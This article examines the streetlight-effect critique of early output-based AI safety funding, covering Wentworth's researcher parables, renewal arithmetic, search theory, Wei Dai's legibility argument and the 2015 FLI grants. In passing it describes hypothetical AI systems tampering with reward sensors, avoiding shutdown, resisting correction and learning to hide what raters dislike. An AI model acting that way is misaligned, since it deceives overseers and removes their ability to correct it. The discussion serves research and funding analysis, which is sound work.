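# The streetlight-effect critique of output-based AI safety funding, and its defenses

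## What the critics charge and what the defenders answer

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, intended or not. Philanthropists funded much of the early work. Output-based funding means choosing or renewing grants by results that outsiders can see, such as published papers, working demonstrations or benchmarks (standard tests that score a system). Critics who make the streetlight-effect argument say that early AI safety funders relied on such results, and so drew money and people toward easy problems and away from those likely to decide whether advanced AI is safe. Defenders answer that the grants built a credible field and trained researchers, that funders had no good way to judge more abstract work, and that researchers may not yet have been able to make progress on the hardest problems.

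The name comes from an old joke. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. John Wentworth applied the joke to most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). "Streetlighting" means working where results are easy to get or see instead of where the answer is likely to be.

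### The funder's position in 2015

Philanthropists who took an interest in AI safety in 2015 found very few people to fund. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest early philanthropic funder. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he counted only "a few organizations" focused on reducing the risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Machine learning researchers had little professional reason to take up the subject.

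The people who cared about the subject also disagreed about what the problem was. In a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, reported that some of the people he consulted thought researchers would solve alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what their operators want) along the way, simply by making AI useful. Others saw many open problems and had no idea how to start on them. Most fell somewhere in between. The choice of problem matters enormously to a funder who believes the second group, while one who believes the first can back almost any competent project and lose little.

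No result could be checked against the final goal, which concerned machines that did not exist. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but also thought it could plausibly be more than a century away, and he granted that early work "could easily be futile". A funder of malaria drugs can wait for trial results, but Dewey complained that a philanthropist trying to affect the long-run course of civilisation can't run several experiments and keep the intervention that worked. His answer was field building, which means spending to increase the number, skill and standing of researchers rather than to solve a given problem. He said growth in the field could at least be measured and tracked, though he wasn't sure it was the right thing to aim for.

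That remark is weaker evidence of streetlighting than it looks, though a critic could quote it as an admission. Dewey wanted to track the size and quality of a research community, which is a proxy, but a different one from requiring each grantee to produce papers.

### The terms of the dispute

An accident problem is unintended harmful behaviour by a machine learning system, caused by faulty design. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot only for getting dirt off the floor. If a vase is in the way of the quickest route, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward. A researcher can build a simulated room, count the broken vases, change the reward and count again.

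The hard problems are the questions critics consider decisive, chiefly how to align systems more capable than the people overseeing them. If a company asked an AI system to write the control software for a power grid, the system might return millions of lines of code built on methods that none of the company's engineers understood. Even if the code passed every test they could think of, the engineers couldn't tell whether it was sound. They also couldn't train the system to do better, because training needs somebody to judge which answers are good. People disagree about which questions count as hard problems, and theorists who agree that most of the field is taking the wrong approach may still disagree about the right one.

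The two categories also overlap. Karnofsky gave the example of a system that learns to maximise a reward signal, as an Atari-playing program learns to maximise its score. A much more capable version, operating outside a game, might get a high reward most reliably by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then avoiding being switched off. This is by definition an accident problem, because the fault lies in the reward. But the people in charge would see a signal of perfect success, and the behaviour might not appear until the system was quite sophisticated. A toy version of the problem suits a small, clear experiment, while a critic would count the full version among the hard problems. So a paper's topic does not show which kind of problem it addresses.

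Conceptual work clarifies what the problem is or what a solution would be, often without experiments. An example is asking what it would mean for a machine to accept correction from its operators when it can foresee and prevent that correction. Such work may produce only a definition, or an argument that an attractive definition fails. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is conceptual work. Empirical work involves building or training a system and observing what it does. Dewey singled out a joint project by the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, in which a person rated a system's behaviour and the system learned from the ratings.

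Output is legible when someone outside the work, such as a funder or reviewer, can understand and judge it. A table showing that a new reward cuts broken vases from forty to five in a hundred simulated runs would be legible to nearly anyone. Theoretical work can be legible too, since other mathematicians can check a complete proof even if they have no idea whether the theorem bears on AI. Empirical work can be only partly legible, as when an experiment's numbers are clear but the reason they matter is not.

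*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post from November 2025, uses "legible" in a second sense, to describe problems that decision makers can grasp rather than the output of a grant. Its concern is that work on problems leaders already recognise speeds up the arrival of advanced AI. Someone could accept this objection without accepting the streetlight critique, or the reverse.

### Four claims inside one charge

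The critique sounds like a single accusation, but it contains four claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next:

1. Funders made visible output a condition of getting or keeping money.
2. This changed what people worked on.
3. The favoured problems were easier than the neglected ones and mattered less.
4. The neglected problems could have used the money.

Grant announcements, renewal terms and funders' stated reasons can help show whether funders made visible output a condition. Open Philanthropy's stated principle was nearly the opposite. Karnofsky wrote that building a field requires backing groups largely for their leadership and mission rather than for immediate plans for impact, and Dewey described grants to academics that rested on long conversations with professors and students. But funders may not follow their stated principles, and a condition can operate without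 anyone writing it down. If only one of two applicants has a paper to show, a programme officer may choose that applicant because of it, even if the rules don't mention papers.

To show that the money changed what people worked on, critics would have to compare that work with what those people would have done otherwise. University researchers already need publications to get jobs, so a professor who takes a safety grant and writes conference papers may have written conference papers anyway. The grant may even have drawn that professor away from work unrelated to safety, which few critics would count as a loss. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to people who left conceptual work because nobody would fund it, or who reshaped a project to have something to show by the renewal date.

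The claim about easier and less important problems makes two judgements, and the critics need both, because an easy problem that matters is worth solving. *The Field of AI Alignment* itself allows that the easy things might turn out to be the right ones. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post about choosing research problems in general, gives one argument against starting with them. If a project needs solutions to both A and C, and C may be impossible to solve, the work on A is wasted if C fails. The risk is greatest when A gives quick feedback, because the researcher then feels constant progress. The post makes an exception for cases where solving A would help with C or at least reveal how hard C is. Much of the dispute over AI safety grants is about whether that exception applies, that is, whether researchers can learn anything about overseeing far more capable systems from experiments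 on today's. People who disagree about the hard problems will answer differently, so this claim is the hardest of the four to test.

A grant can pay a researcher to think for three years without a publishable result, but it cannot supply the researcher or the idea. The critics' claim that the neglected problems could have used the money therefore holds only if there were people able to do the work who would have kept at it with more funding, or with funding that allowed more time before results were due.

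A critic who says that output-based funding set the field back has to establish all four points. Evidence that funders liked papers does not, on its own, show that this preference did harm.

### Four defenses

The credibility defense is that work in a form leading AI researchers already respected gave them a reason to listen. Karnofsky wanted these researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks. Defenders who argue this way can accept all four claims, because they hold that the standing the field gained outweighs whatever it lost by choosing easier problems.

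A second defense is that a modest paper on a modest problem is worth funding as training if its author goes on to something harder. Dewey expected much of the best research to come from doctoral students who encountered the subject early. He thought recruiting them was among the best ways to prepare even if advanced AI came soon, because they already had many of the necessary skills.

The gains in credibility and training can be real even if all the critics' claims are true, since a field can win respect and attract able people while working on the wrong things. The size of those gains then matters, especially how many of the people who trained on easy problems later moved to hard ones.

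Other defenders point to the funders' limited ability to judge the research. In explaining a 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy said that it was difficult to find people clearly qualified to assess the institute's work. A defender can accept that funders relied on visible output and say that they had nothing better. This disputes, at least as a practical matter, the claim that the neglected problems could have used the money, because a funder unable to tell good conceptual work from bad would have paid for a lot of both. Even so, there may have been good conceptual work to fund.

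The remaining defense is that the hard problems were not yet tractable, where tractability means how much progress an additional unit of money or effort is expected to produce. If nobody knew how to begin, extra funding would have achieved little until there were better ideas or more capable systems to study. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, but conceded that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. This defense is difficult to assess because people mostly find out whether a problem is tractable by funding attempts to solve it.

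### A rival explanation

Funders may have favoured machine learning because they wanted research that would apply to powerful AI, rather than because its results were easy to see. They may have expected such AI to come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He had once given weight to the argument that present technical work would be irrelevant because the important methods would have changed so much by the time such AI arrived. A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened that argument for him, since the methods of 2016 might still be in use. By 2017 Dewey's rule of thumb for grants was to ask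 whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do anything a human can, arrived within about 20 years. The advisers whom Open Philanthropy consulted about MIRI agreed strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came through deep learning in that time. A funder who reasons this way will prefer machine learning research even when its results are slow and unclear.

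Most grants fit both explanations, because experiments on neural networks are relevant to deep learning and also produce results that outsiders can see. The informative cases are those where the explanations imply different funding choices. A funder who mainly wanted visible output should have been fairly happy with published theorems from MIRI, whatever their connection to neural networks. A funder betting on deep learning should have been willing to pay for loose, unfinished conceptual work, provided it concerned systems that learn. Karnofsky's list of promising technical challenges does include some from an approach that the researcher Paul Christiano had set out in a series of blog posts, unlike research measured by benchmark scores. But being on the list doesn't mean the work received a grant, and a funder can have both motives.

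If the rival explanation is correct, it undercuts the claim that funders required visible output. It leaves open whether the problems they passed over mattered more, and whether work on those problems could have used the money. A funder can neglect the right problem for a respectable reason. But asking such a funder to be more patient with invisible progress would change very little, so a critic would instead have to argue about where powerful AI was going to come from.

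## How rewarding visible results can select for easy problems

A funder who has no preference for easy problems can still fill a field with people working on them. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* uses three invented researchers, Alice, Bob and Carol, to explain how this could happen.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees, and each enters a training programme or gets a short grant. Alice chooses to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its operators can't check. Suppose a thief tapes a photograph of a full vault over a security camera's lens. An AI system guarding the building might work out that the vault is empty, but operators who see only the camera feed would reward it for reporting that all is well. Bob chooses debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite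 sides of a question and a person decides which one won.

After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, but she correctly realises that she is making no progress on it and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some toy results. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether advanced AI is safe, but Bob can show his results and feels that he is advancing, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that he is making progress on something, but very hard to measure what his work does for humanity's survival.

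Wentworth allows that Alice might instead carry on until she burns out, or that funders might see, again correctly, that she has produced nothing and stop paying. A funder does the selecting only in that last version. If Alice quits while her grant still has months to run, nobody has required visible output from her. So the story better supports the claim that a field can drift toward easy problems than the claim that funders caused the drift.

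Wentworth concedes that the easy problems may be the right ones. That is consistent with this model, which implies only that easy problems would fill the field whether or not they were valuable, so the popularity of a line of research is poor evidence of its worth.

He thinks AI companies select among theories in much the same way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's views imply that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another's views, read generously, seem to permit racing, so the company adopts those. Even if philanthropists rewrote all their renewal rules, it would not affect this kind of selection.

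Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices how bad sensor tampering could get. In extreme cases the operators could not detect that anything was wrong, so they could not find a fault, fix it and try again, and they would have no reliable signal for training the system. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real difficulty. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start and turns back to something easier.

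She finds her reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem manageable and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say solving an easier version is useful marginal progress, or that she only means to help with near-term systems, which will then solve the harder problems. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never considers the matter, because the people around her act as though her work is useful.

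More patient funding would do little for Carol, who gave up long before any renewal date. It might have helped Alice more, though she had concluded that she had no way forward, and more time does not provide one. When a commenter asked whether people really flinch like this, another replied that they certainly do, and that five years earlier people were more open about it, saying that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI safety. This is only one person's recollection, and it describes a deliberate choice about money and friendship rather than a reflex.

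### The arithmetic of renewal

Some invented numbers show how quickly selection could work. Of 100 researchers, 50 work on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In each round, the funder renews only the researchers in either group who have a result to show. That is 20% of those remaining in the hard group and 80% in the easy group.

| | Hard problem | Easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
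| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 32 | 94% |

The ratio of the easy group to the hard group quadruples every round, because the easy group's 80% renewal rate is four times the hard group's 20%. An auditor could read every renewal decision and find no sign that the funder preferred the easy problem. But the result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If 60% of the hard group were renewed each round, 18 would remain after two rounds, alongside 32 from the easy group, and the easy problem's share would be only 64%.

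Real fields also take in new people. Suppose 50 newcomers join each group after every round. The groups then settle at about 62 people on the hard problem and 250 on the easy one, so the easy share levels off at 80%. But 50 of those 62 have just arrived. Among people who have survived at least one renewal, 94% work on the easy problem, and these are presumably the people who supervise students and review grants. If newcomers instead choose topics by copying the people already there, the easy share keeps rising.

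The table also shows only the number of people, not the value of their results. A grant for the easy problem is four times as likely to produce a result as a grant for the hard one. The funder is therefore losing the better investment if a result on the hard problem is worth more than four on the easy one, but the drift is sensible if it is worth less. The renewal figures can't establish which is true, and this is why Wentworth's concession matters so much.

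The example also leaves out ability, since everyone in the hard group has the same chance of a result and the 40 people who leave in the first round are just unlucky. In reality, some researchers are better than others, and results are some evidence of who they are. A funder could use that evidence without favouring easy problems by comparing people only with others working on similar problems. Renewing the best half of each group would leave 25 people in each. But the funder would then have to judge which of several people without publishable results had made the most progress, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone qualified to make such judgements about MIRI.

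### Paying for one task out of two

In the selection story, each researcher keeps doing the same kind of work, and the field changes because some of them leave. Rewards can also change what the remaining researchers work on. The economics paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention among several tasks. In the main version of the model, the burden of working depends only on the employee's total effort, so moving an hour from one task to another adds no burden. If the employer raises the pay for one task, the employee shifts some attention to it from the others.

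A safety researcher might have 40 hours a week to divide between writing papers and thinking about a problem that may never yield one. If a funder rewards papers, each hour of writing becomes more valuable to the researcher, while the reward for an hour of thinking stays the same. The funder can't reward progress on the hard problem because it can't measure it, so it can only reduce the imbalance by weakening the reward for papers. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, as opponents of incentives based on school test scores had argued. This can hold even when the employer has good, objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. A better way of counting papers would not help, because progress on the hard problem would still be unmeasured.

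Rewarding visible results can select for easy problems, but paying a fixed wage instead makes sense only if people will do worthwhile work without being paid by results. Many researchers will, but a funder who stops rewarding output also pays the ones who won't. A fixed salary on a one-year grant still rewards output if the funder looks at publications before deciding on the second year. Researchers know this and will favor work they can publish before that decision.

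If selection matters more than incentives, individual researchers should keep their topics while those on hard problems drop out. If incentives matter more, the same people should move toward safer projects as a grant renewal approaches. Some testimony supports the second pattern. One researcher, commenting on Wentworth's post, said that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should, and that he would have stopped sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. He also thought that one good paper was well worth having, because it showed that its author could do the work. Another commenter described several months-long attempts at the hard version of the problem, alone and unfunded, each ending in burnout. People who recognise themselves in a post are the most likely to reply to it, so these accounts show that both selection and incentives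 operate, but not how often.

### The case for starting under the streetlight

The drunk in the joke may be searching sensibly, because he has a decent chance of seeing his keys if they are under the light, but might step over them in the dark park. In search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost objects, the rule is to look where p × q / c is highest. Here p is the chance that the keys are in a place, q is the chance that one search will find them if they are there, and c is the time, money or effort that search takes.

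Suppose the two searches take the same effort. The drunk thinks there is a 20% chance that he dropped the keys under the light, and if they are there, a search would find them half the time. He thinks there is an 80% chance that they are in the park, but if they are there, a search would find them only 2% of the time. Looking under the light succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and looking in the park with probability 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. He should start under the light, even though he thinks the keys are probably in the park.

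He shouldn't keep searching under the light, however, because each failed search makes it less likely that the keys are there and more likely that they are in the park.

| Failed searches under the light | Chance keys are under the light | Chance next search there succeeds | Chance a park search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
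| 3 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

After three failures he should go to the park. This is the reasoning behind the tractability defense, and it is a good argument. It justifies starting with problems that probably don't contain the answer, and it includes a condition for leaving them.

A second searcher who starts out believing that the chance is 0.03 for the light and 0.97 for the park would follow the same rule straight to the park, since 0.03 × 0.5 is 0.015 and 0.97 × 0.02 is about 0.019. The first searcher held the same beliefs after three failures. A critic and a defender can therefore agree about the rule, and about how hard it is to see in the dark, and still want to fund different work. They may disagree only about whether people have already looked properly under the light.

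The rule gives defenders less support when there are many searchers. If a funder can pay for 100 independent searches, the best plan with the first set of numbers is to spend six under the light and 94 in the park, which finds the keys about 88% of the time. Reversing the split finds them about 29% of the time. So tractability can justify where the first few people look, but not necessarily where most of a field ends up. Defenders can object that this calculation assumes a fixed set of easy problems that searchers soon exhaust, while in machine learning every new generation of systems makes new problems tractable.

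They can also say that working under the light may make it easier to search the park. If experiments on today's systems produced tools that raised q in the park from 0.02 to 0.10, a search there would be five times as likely to succeed. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* makes an exception for easy problems that help with the hard one. Leo Gao, a researcher who commented on Wentworth's post, gave an example from AI. For years, experts on language argued that neural networks learned only surface patterns, and that making them bigger brought them no closer to real understanding. Gao thinks this belief was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, and that more direct attempts at general intelligence did no better.

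### Disagreements about p and q

In another discussion, Wentworth argued for a low p under the light. He said that problems with good feedback are ones people can see coming, so they don't especially need research to stop them. The dangerous problems, in his view, are those where feedback fails, as when a system tampers with its sensors. If he is right, a place is well lit partly because the keys are not there, and p falls as q rises. He also proposed a test for research that approaches the hard problem indirectly. It should be general enough to stay relevant after other people have solved the rest of the problem and changed many things in the process. He thinks most work on present-day systems fails this test.

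His opponents' replies are mostly about q. Theorists who believe in a set of core hard problems list different ones, and Paul Christiano once wrote out 27 points on which he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known theorist. So most of these people must be wrong about something important, and anyone who sticks to one list may spend years on the wrong problems. Many items on the lists are also too vague to work on directly. "Nobody knows what is going on inside these networks" gives a researcher nothing definite to do until someone turns it into a problem with a recognisable solution, such as editing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. On this view, much of the work that seems to avoid the hard problem is an ordinary part of making it specific enough to study.

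This makes three of Carol's excuses look better. Adding a simplifying assumption and solving an easier version first are standard techniques in mathematics and engineering, and there are respectable reasons to care about near-term systems. But the engineer has to return to the full problem eventually, and Wentworth doubts that will happen. He thinks some people, especially physicists, can make progress on it now, and he blames recruitment for how few of them there are.

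One critic of the post thought that people working on hard problems tend to persist with doomed approaches, and guessed that this had harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting had. His example was decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. He believed it had once taken up about 30% of researchers' time, though he asked others to correct the figure. As he understood it, MIRI's leaders had thought several problems needed solving and had concentrated on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire for. If so, the most prominent conceptual programme in the field was partly streetlighting too.

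Nobody has measured p or q, so a funder has to choose values for the formula, if only implicitly. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offers an answer to its title question based on many years' thought and a detailed survey of progress, then asks readers to do their best to prove it wrong.

### When a paper counts as finding the keys

In the streetlight parable, the drunk can tell whether he has found his keys. Searching where the light is would not work without that knowledge. Output-based funding is most open to criticism here, because funders may not be able to tell whether a visible result makes AI safer.

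Suppose a funder counts a published paper as finding the keys. At the rates from the renewal example, a project under the light produces a paper 80% of the time and one in the park 20% of the time, wherever the keys are. The funder therefore chooses the project under the light, and p, the chance that the keys are there, no longer affects the decision.

The more serious damage comes later, when the funder judges the results. If three projects under the light produce three papers and no keys, the funder should count them as three failed searches, lower p from 0.20 to 0.03, and move the money elsewhere. Instead, the funder records three successes and sees no reason to leave. Alice's failure goes unrecorded because she had nothing to publish, so the next newcomer may spend the same few months learning the same thing. Several commenters suggested that people write up failed attempts, which would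 take little effort and would at least show others where someone has already looked.

Other sciences also reward papers and still make progress. In a discussion of cancer research, Wentworth attributed this to clinical trials, which eventually show which treatments work, however much poor research came before them. Alignment has no equivalent test for systems more capable than their overseers. A funder can safely judge progress by papers only while something else can show that the papers aren't leading anywhere. This weakens the tractability defense but doesn't refute it, since a funder may have been right to start with easy problems even if it had no way to tell when to stop.

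### Whether the post is fair to the field

Leo Gao's second objection was that most work in every field is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. He thought at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference contributed nothing to general intelligence, yet AI had advanced alarmingly fast. By this reasoning, the fact that most alignment research is streetlighting, even if shown, is weak evidence about whether the field is succeeding.

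Wentworth agreed that a large amount of bad work did not prove failure, but he complained that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most attention and imitators. Gao answered that this had been true of AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on how performance improves with scale, though both look important now.

Gao put forward interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, as research that might generalise to much more capable systems. Wentworth unexpectedly agreed. He thought most of the work was poor, but that the pressures on the field were not too bad and that it might plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as seemed available. Interpretability researchers run experiments on existing systems and publish plenty of visible results, so even the main proponent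 of the streetlight critique does not object to empirical work as such. Gao also named four other areas, including research on helping people supervise systems that outperform them. Wentworth considered these basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than humans, though he allowed that alarming demonstrations could help the political cause of AI safety, which partly supports the credibility defense.

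Other readers objected to the way Wentworth argues. *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers anyone who disagrees to other posts. It then speculates about what goes wrong in researchers' thinking, which Wentworth admits is unfair to them. One reviewer dismissed this as "armchair psychologizing", and another thought most of the post was a complaint by someone who likes physics-style research that the average researcher has different taste. A commenter who works on these questions called the verdict on Bob massively overconfident, since theoretical objections to debate don't rule out combining it with other imperfect methods.

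This objection seriously weakens Carol's story. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation when argued out of the first. But a person with several good reasons for a choice would also have another one ready, so an outsider can't use the model to tell the two apart. Contrary to what the flinching model would suggest, researchers are often receptive when someone engages with the details of their work, and sometimes change direction, according to one participant in the discussion who shares many of Wentworth's worries.

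The objection is much weaker against the example of Alice and Bob. That example needs no claim about motives, since Alice is honest and right about her prospects, and Bob may be as clever as anyone. It requires only that one kind of work produce visible results more often than the other, which someone could in principle check in grant records. Some of Wentworth's critics accept this much. The one who complained about decision theory thought bad incentives explained streetlighting better than a lack of talent did. That critic wanted funders to pay people more when their results were hard to assess, to make up for the publications and recognition they would miss.

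A more sympathetic reviewer praised both models but questioned the idea that researchers must always keep the final problem in mind. Someone with well-developed taste might do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity. If so, a funder who required researchers to work directly on the hard problems could do a different kind of harm.

### Solving problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, who has written about neglected AI risks for many years, goes beyond the criticism that easy problems waste money and talent. He argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving some legible problems may do harm. A problem is legible in his sense if company leaders and policymakers can recognize it. They may miss an illegible problem because it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot.

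Dai reasons that leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem, but may well release one whose unsolved problems they don't understand. So solving a legible problem brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Suppose a company's leaders know of three problems and will hold back a system until researchers have solved them, which will take six years at the present rate. A fourth problem, which the leaders don't understand, will take five. If a philanthropist pays for more work on the first three and researchers solve them in four years, the leaders will release the system with the fourth still unsolved. Every grant will have succeeded, but the outcome will be worse than without them, because researchers would otherwise have solved the fourth problem a year before the release.

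Dai's argument implies that explaining an obscure problem to leaders is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for a solution. It also implies that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once leaders understand the problem, if other obscure ones remain. Dai thinks that problems leaders find obscure are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too. This connects his argument to the streetlight critique, because a funder that backs what it can easily understand may be paying for work that hastens deployment.

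Dai cites a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that a legible problem sometimes has to be solved first. Researchers may need to learn to align present systems, for example by training them on people's ratings, before they can align more capable ones. Dai answers that even then, still more obscure problems may be safer and more valuable to work on. Wentworth, commenting on the post, was less worried about false confidence than about progress on legible problems making the illegible ones worse. His main example was training on ratings, where a system that learns to please its raters may also learn to hide what they would dislike.

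The most damaging objection is to what one commenter called the halt assumption, Dai's premise that leaders will stop if they can see unsolved alignment problems. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly called itself "MechaHitler", a safety failure that was unusually easy to understand. About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth $200 million. Another commenter expected competition to push leaders into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

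If leaders will release systems on roughly the same date whatever researchers do, solving a legible problem doesn't bring that date forward. The released system has one fewer problem, so ordinary safety work on legible problems is valuable again. The commenter who identified the halt assumption also suggested that legible problems may tend to be the important ones. In that case, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation.

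Dai responded by narrowing his claim to safety problems that are likely to delay a release. His examples for most AI companies were systems that help with terrorism on request or say they want to cause human extinction, and for xAI he suggested "wokeness". The narrower claim is easier to defend but covers far fewer problems. A funder who wanted to follow it would need to know which problems companies would delay a release to solve, and these probably don't include most of the accident problems that a philanthropist might support.

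Others disputed the sharp line between problems that leaders understand and problems they don't. Leaders may come to understand a problem gradually, and research on a half-understood problem often makes it clearer to everybody. People also disagree about which problems leaders already understand. One commenter traced much of Dai's logic to a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and suggested that people who run experiments on current systems may accept that logic but believe that company executives don't yet understand the problems those experiments address. If executives don't understand them, a clear demonstration in a published paper is the kind of work Dai recommends.

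## The Future of Life Institute grants competition of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in the Boston area, invited researchers to apply for grants to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy considered these the first grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. FLI published its criteria in full, and Open Philanthropy later published its opinion of the results, so outsiders can compare what the funders asked for with what they got.

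Elon Musk had pledged $10 million after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, and FLI set aside about $6 million of it for this first round. Applicants had from 22 January to 1 March to send a first proposal (Future of Life Institute, *Grants Timeline*, 2015). FLI received about 300 proposals, asking for about $100 million in total, and invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). In July it chose 37 projects and planned to give them about $7 million.

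The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that then shared staff with Open Philanthropy, explains why. There were more good proposals than Musk's donation could cover. FLI also had to spend his money evenly over three years, which made it hard to fund shorter projects. Open Philanthropy had a field-building reason as well, because it worried that talented applicants would lose interest in AI safety if FLI turned them down.

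### What the call asked for

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 request for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview*, required research to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial and excluded work that only made it more capable. The institute gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far surpass its abilities at the time. Applicants could study advanced AI directly or choose a near-term problem if solving it was likely to be an important first step.

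FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, as they do for the big American science agencies, and a panel then ranked them by expected benefit per dollar. It was to consider eight factors:

1. intellectual merit, rigour and originality
2. the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success
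3. the chance of opening new lines of research
4. feasibility in the time available
5. the team's qualifications
6. the grant's part in someone's career
7. cost effectiveness
8. outreach to other researchers and the public

The second factor resembles the rule from search theory, and FLI said it would support risky research if the possible payoff was large enough. But feasibility also counts separately as the fourth factor, so a proposal on a hard problem could lose marks twice for the same weakness, once because it would probably fail and again because three years was too short.

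### Whether applicants needed publications

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that applicants did not need earlier publications on the topic, because it wanted researchers to move into areas that were new to them. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) also said that a lack of any publications or academic credentials would not disqualify anyone. Applicants still had to send a full list of their publications, and reviewers considered their qualifications.

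FLI rewarded the promise of visible results. It told applicants that strong proposals would say what they aimed to produce and in which year. Its examples were publications, algorithms, software and events, so applicants did not have to promise a paper.

The renewal terms matter more to the streetlight critique. The Future of Life Institute made multi-year grants depend on an annual report and warned that the report was not a formality. A committee would read the reports and probably end some grants, cut others and offer a few grantees more money. To be renewed, a researcher had to show that the work was "progressing appropriately" and still in the spirit of the proposal. Alice, the researcher in Wentworth's story who learns only why her problem is hard, might have persuaded a sympathetic committee that this was progress, but Bob could have made his case much more easily with his toy results.

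So the call gives some support to a mild form of the claim that funders required visible output in return for funding. FLI also said it wanted projects that would otherwise go undone because they were long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It thought a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science. These statements are hard to reconcile with the view that FLI simply wanted safe, publishable work.

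### The 37 projects

Several of the winners were working on what critics would call hard problems. In the abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI proposed toy models of "corrigible" agents, which have no incentive to resist when programmers try to correct their goals. Another project concerned a self-improving system that must be sure its successor will be safe. If the system accepts any action that the successor can prove safe, it has to trust the successor's proofs. An inconsistent proof system could prove any action safe, and by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent and sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. The researchers planned to build simple agents that used partial solutions to this problem.

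One grantee proposed having AI systems make the choices a human operator would have made if involved. This would require people to supervise decisions too complex for them to reason about unaided, which is the difficulty the engineers faced with the power grid software in the earlier example.

FLI funded a study of a tendency very like the streetlight effect. The applicant wrote that people "suffer from 'near-sightedness'" and are better at answering questions that are close at hand. The project would estimate the strength of this tendency and use the result to advise the field on what to fund. The abstract also gives a good reason to favour near-term problems. Other people can take up long-term problems later, but work on near-term problems has to happen now or not at all.

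The rest included projects on human control of autonomous weapons, robots that explain their decisions and the economic effects of AI, as well as a one-day meeting in Washington about the future of work. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which studied when advanced AI might arrive and published its findings as online articles, got $49,310 for a year (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety. Its staff thought it was too early to be confident about which directions would matter, so they hoped many kinds of experts would try different parts of the problem. A funder that can support many researchers should take this approach when it knows little about where the useful results lie.

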